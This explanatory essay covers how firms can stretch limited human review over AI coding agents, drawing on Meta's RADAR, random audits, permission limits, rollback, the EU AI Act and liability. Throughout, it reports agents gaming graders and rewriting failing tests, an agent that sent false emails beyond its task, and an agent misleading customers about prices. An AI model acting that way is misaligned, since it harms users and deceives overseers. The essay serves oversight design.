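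The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is one person's impression of a model in its first weeks of release. If he is right, a reviewer that catches 80% of faults this year could catch fewer next year without changing, as agents get better at producing work it rates highly.

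Another AI system added to check the reviewer would also need checking, and it may make some of the same errors as the systems below it. At some point the shop needs evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It could count the refunds it pays each week, or ask a wholesale customer to place the same order twice.

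## How can limited human attention cover more agents?

Reviewers' time is limited, so a firm has to choose what they check. Suppose the online shop's agents submit 1,000 changes a month, 20 of which contain a serious fault, and its reviewers have time to check 100 properly. If they pick at random, they will see about two of the faulty changes. If they instead check the 100 that a scoring system rates riskiest, and 12 of those are faulty, they will see six times as many in the same time. The other eight still go live unread, so the shop also needs ways to limit the damage from them or reduce the amount of work that needs checking.

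### Sending only risky changes to people

The largest published test of this idea comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the changes that people merged roughly doubled in length. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer.

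RADAR puts each change written by an agent through several checks. It first excludes sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting rules. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Normally only the safest 20% of changes go further, but the limit is 50% for those made using approved sets of instructions with a good safety record. Next, a language model reads the code and rejects it if it finds any sign of risk or its confidence is below 8 out of 10. A change that passes every check goes in after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer.

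RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 code changes and merged 332,000. Meta's developers reverted its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The median review took 35% less time than human review.

RADAR handles the changes that were already safest, so these ratios don't show that automated review works better than human review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In the shop's case, that would put 12 faults among 100 flagged changes and eight among the other 900. The flagged changes would be faulty 13.5 times as often as the others, even if nobody reviewed anything. Meta could measure the effect of review itself by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

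The low incident rate is still useful evidence for a firm deciding which reviews to drop. Meta's experts also examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The evidence for dropping more reviews is weaker. Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they publish only overall rates, not separate rates from before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

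In *EviSearch* (2026), two AI agents extract data from clinical trials into a table, and a person checks the entries where the agents disagree. Checking 15.6% of the entries this way raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, whereas checking the same number at random would have raised it to 93.0%. More than half of the remaining errors were in entries that both agents had left empty, and a person had to check 63.4% of the table to reach those. Checking disagreements can't reveal something that both agents overlooked, such as the wholesale customers' repeat orders.

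A firm can also predict the wrong thing. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) trained a model on 33,707 agent-written pull requests. The model ranked a pull request that needed a lot of review effort above one that didn't about 96% of the time. But effort depends largely on size, and a small change can be dangerous, such as the one-line change that cuts the duplicate-charge limit from 60 seconds to 30. Such a model is more useful for planning reviewers' time than for deciding what they can skip. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) similarly presents its predictions as help for reviewers, not as decisions.

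*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes fast review lanes for low-risk changes and stricter lanes for core components, but doesn't test them. It warns that a risky change could end up in the fast lane, and suggests checking the routing decisions too. Reviewing a random sample of changes is a good way to check them, because the sample can include changes that the risk model classified as low-risk.

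### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a large company's agents submit 30,000 changes a day, and auditors check 300 at random and find no faults. If 1% of all changes were faulty, the chance of this happening would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 30,000 is 300, so there could still be up to about 300 faults a day despite the clean audit.

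| Changes audited without finding a fault | Fault rate is probably below | Faults this allows per 30,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 |

The table assumes that auditors notice every fault. If they catch only 60%, the fault rate could be nearly 1.7%, or about 500 faults a day, even if a sample of 300 looks clean. At 15 minutes per change, auditing the sample takes 75 hours, or a day's work for about ten people.

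The sample size needed to estimate agents' fault rate barely depends on how much they produce. A random sample of 300 changes can be used to estimate the fault rate of 3 million changes about as precisely as that of 30,000, so the work of auditing doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. But at the same fault rate, 3 million changes contain 100 times as many faults as 30,000.

Audits measure ordinary quality well. If 12 of the 300 changes are faulty, the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%, and ten days of similar results would narrow that range to about 3.4% to 4.8%. The company could then compare two agents, or notice that an update had made one worse.

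Random audits work less well for rare disasters. Suppose one change in a million would expose every customer's card details. At 30,000 changes a day, the company would merge such a change about every 33 days. Auditors who read a random 1% of changes would come across one about every nine years, after roughly a hundred had gone live. Checking more of the riskiest changes helps only if the risk model gives the dangerous ones high scores.

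Audits can also deter human employees from cutting corners. Suppose cutting a corner saves an employee effort worth $40, and auditors check 1% of the work. The employee loses on average by cutting the corner if getting caught costs them more than $4,000, as losing a job usually would. An AI agent has no job to lose, so the prospect of an audit may have no effect on it. Audits could still give the agent's provider a reason to prevent faults, if the contract makes the provider pay in proportion to the faults found in the sample.

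A fault in one AI agent's work can tell auditors much more about other agents than a fault in one employee's work tells them about other employees, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. If auditors find that an agent has rewritten a failing test to make it pass, the company can search all other changes made by its agents for the same problem and update the instructions for every copy.

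### Limiting what agents may do

People also spend time approving agents' actions, and a firm can save much of that time by deciding in advance which actions an agent may take. An agent that fixes page layouts doesn't need access to the payment system, and if the firm withholds that access, nobody has to watch for misuse.

Such limits take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Overly tight limits also stop useful work. A coding agent that can't read the payment logs may be unable to find the cause of the double charges. And an agent that is allowed to change payment code can still block wholesale customers by mistake.

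Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an AI classifier that blocks actions it considers dangerous. In the experiment where people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, according to the website Hyrax, and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. But *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly when the agent made changes by editing files. Relying on the classifier probably makes better use of people's time than having them answer hundreds of approval requests, but agents still need firm limits.

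*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record of editing web pages would not count as evidence that the agent can handle refunds, and some actions would always require approval. It also recommends testing whether a rejection actually stops the action, because some review systems record the rejection without blocking the action.

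In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a file that lists what a group of agents may do and where they must stop for a person. Separate software would enforce it, so safety would not depend on the agents' restraint. They built a prototype that demonstrates the main mechanisms, but have not measured whether it prevents harm or saves supervisors time.

### Making actions reversible

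If people can undo an agent's mistakes quickly, they have less reason to check every action beforehand. Few actions seem to be irreversible, with Anthropic's data putting the share at about 0.8%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). If agents take 10,000 actions a day, about 80 would be irreversible. At two minutes each, a person could check those 80 in under three hours, while checking all 10,000 would take about 333 hours.

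This requires somebody to recognise irreversible actions before they happen. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Lee Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, recounts asking an agent to create a button while automatic approval was on. The agent also clicked the button, connected to an old email agent without safeguards, and sent false emails to fifty colleagues. Unlike creating a button, sending an email isn't easy to undo. Boonstra's team then added a permission check before every tool use.

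Backups help only if the agent can't damage them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the same failure could damage both the main data and the backups. A firm therefore needs to keep backups under separate credentials and practise restoring them, which takes storage and staff time.

The shop could also release a change gradually, such as by sending 1% of orders through the new payment code for a day. That would limit most damage to those orders. But suppose wholesale customers place 50 repeat orders that day. The chance that none goes through the new code is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the shop would probably learn nothing about the fault that matters most to those customers. A longer trial, or one that deliberately includes wholesale orders, would be a better test.

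Changes also get harder to reverse over time. Undoing the payment fix after an hour might only require restoring an earlier version. After a month, other code may depend on the fix, and the shop may have lost wholesale customers who won't come back.

### Agreeing specifications before work starts

People can also check work faster if they define a correct result before the agent starts. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that development with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. For the payment fix, the specification would define a duplicate charge, name the customers who may repeat an order, and list the files the agent may change. The reviewer could then compare the result with those rules instead of inferring what the agent intended.

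Suppose writing the specification takes 30 minutes and saves 10 minutes in each review. It is worth writing only if the shop uses it for more than three changes or it also prevents mistakes. Specifications therefore save the most attention when many changes follow the same pattern.

Meta does this on a large scale. Its developers write "runbooks", reusable instructions for tasks such as removing unused code, and an agent called RACER uses them to produce about 3,000 merged changes a week. People requested no revisions to 59% of these changes. For mechanical edits that don't involve a language model, reviewers approve the rule that generates the edits, and RADAR can then accept every resulting change without an AI review of each one.

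One approval can cover thousands of changes, but one mistake in the approved rule can affect all of them. The shop should therefore ask somebody who deals with the wholesale customers to read the specification, which takes less time than reviewing 600 lines of code.

### Limiting how much agents may submit

If reviewers still can't keep up, the firm can accept fewer changes. In the earlier queue example, reviewers could handle 120 changes a week, and the average change took eight working hours when 115 arrived. If the firm set a limit of 110, it would give up about 4% of its changes, and the average time for the rest would fall to four working hours.

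The limit has to allow for resubmitted work. If one review in five ends with the agent resubmitting the change, and each resubmission needs a full review, 110 new changes generate about 138 reviews. The queue would then grow indefinitely unless the shop accepted fewer than 96 new changes a week.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can propose to change, already face this choice. According to *The Final Bottleneck*, the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests, while the Pi project automatically closed those from people it didn't trust. Closing them protects reviewers' time but turns away good work from newcomers. Meta bases its limits more on evidence. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, and a good safety record raises that limit. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days.

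A limit on the number of changes encourages developers to submit larger ones. Boonstra describes a pull request so large that no single reviewer could understand it. The team split it into parts, but the parts depended on one another. Reviewers approved some parts while other parts waited, and by the end of the week nobody could test the whole feature. Limiting the reviewer hours each team may use would avoid the incentive to submit larger changes, though somebody would have to estimate how long each review will take.

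### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
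- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. If a provider lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

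The shop's coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, but an agent that screens job applicants could be. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every result. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which seems to allow risk-based review and sampling. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

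Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse what it does. Agents may act too fast for anyone to follow, particularly when working with other agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger that someone thought of in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. Neither would have helped Boonstra's colleagues after the emails had arrived.

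They also find a gap between the provider, which designs the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures or tell the deployer which ones to apply. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign competent people with enough training and authority to oversee it. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties don't clearly oblige the deployer to set up the more complex measures the provider recommends, so a provider could specify a careful review process that its customers never introduce. Providers may also lack the information about the underlying model they need to design good oversight.

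These objections apply most strongly to watching an agent live. A person can intervene in time much more easily if the firm limits the agent's permissions, keeps separate backups and delays irreversible actions. The law would be more useful if it clearly required deployers to maintain such controls as well as appoint someone to watch.

### Making decisions in advance

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for one person to govern more actions than they could approve themselves. The responsible person writes rules for an agent in a legal document that software can also enforce. Before each action the rules cover, a separate system called a legal interlock checks the action against the rules and allows it, denies it, forwards it or escalates it to the person. Of these outcomes, only escalation takes the person's time. Blycha and colleagues compare the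 responsible person to an investor who sets the prices for buying and selling shares in advance and remains responsible for the trades.

The shop's manager might allow refunds of up to $100 to the original card, escalate larger ones, and deny refunds to any other card. If agents make 10,000 refund decisions a day and the interlock escalates 1% of them, the manager receives 100 cases, which take five hours to review at three minutes each. If it escalates 5%, the reviews take 25 hours, so the wording of the rules determines how many people the shop needs to do them.

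The design guards against careless approval. The agent can't create, suppress or bypass an escalation. Each approval covers one specified action, and the record names the person who gave it. If escalations arrive too fast, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Another AI component would learn from the person's past decisions. It could restrict the agent further or suggest a new rule, but only a person could give the agent more authority.

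These protections don't make the rules complete. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays below a spending limit and deals only with approved companies while misleading customers about prices. They suggest having an AI system compare such actions with a broader written standard, though it could make the same mistake as the agent. They also accept that the system can't ensure that people think carefully about escalated cases. A manager who has already approved 50 cases may give the next one little attention, whether or not the record includes the manager's name.

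Nobody has yet tested whether the proposal works. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to measure how much the combined safeguards reduce unlawful actions. The parts closest to existing practice, such as spending limits and escalation above a threshold, don't require their whole legal system. That system also involves registering agents and linking each one to a legally responsible person or company.

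### Giving someone a reason to check

A firm can have the means to check and still choose not to. In the earlier software company example, a $300 review prevented $1,500 of expected losses, but the company bore only 10% of them, so the review saved it just $150. Making the company liable for all the losses would give it a financial reason to pay for the review, although insurance against those losses can remove that reason.

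| Who bears the loss | What the company saves by paying for a $300 review |
|---|---|
| Company bears 10% | $150 |
| Company bears all of it, without insurance | $1,500 |
| Insurer bears all of it, for a fixed premium | $0 |
| Company bears 30%, insurer the rest, for a fixed premium | $450 |
| Insurer bears all of it, with a premium that fully reflects the risk | $1,500 |

If insurance covers all of a company's losses for a fixed premium, the company has no financial reason to check its agents' work. This is moral hazard in its original sense. Insurance encourages checking if the company bears enough of the loss itself or pays a lower premium for careful review. To offer that discount, the insurer needs better evidence of careful review than a record of clicks on "approve". It could plant faults to see whether reviewers notice them, or audit a random sample of merged changes.

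Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Insurance also makes this risk easier for companies to manage. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies that become strictly liable without a practical way to manage or insure the risk may avoid using agents. But insurers will struggle to price rare disasters because they have few past claims to work from. A fault in one widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

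Naming a responsible person gives that person an incentive to check the work. If nobody in particular answers for the payment code, each reviewer can assume that somebody else has checked it. Meta lets developers use automated review for their own changes only if they belong to an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns dealing with urgent failures. These developers have a reason to care whether their code works, since they may be called when it fails.

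Naming a responsible person does little good if that person has no control over the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends assigning responsibility only to people who can affect it. Someone blamed for every fault but never for delays may also reject good work to be safe. At the shop, the person responsible for payments would need time to investigate, authority to reject a change or switch off an agent, and a say in how many changes the agents may submit.
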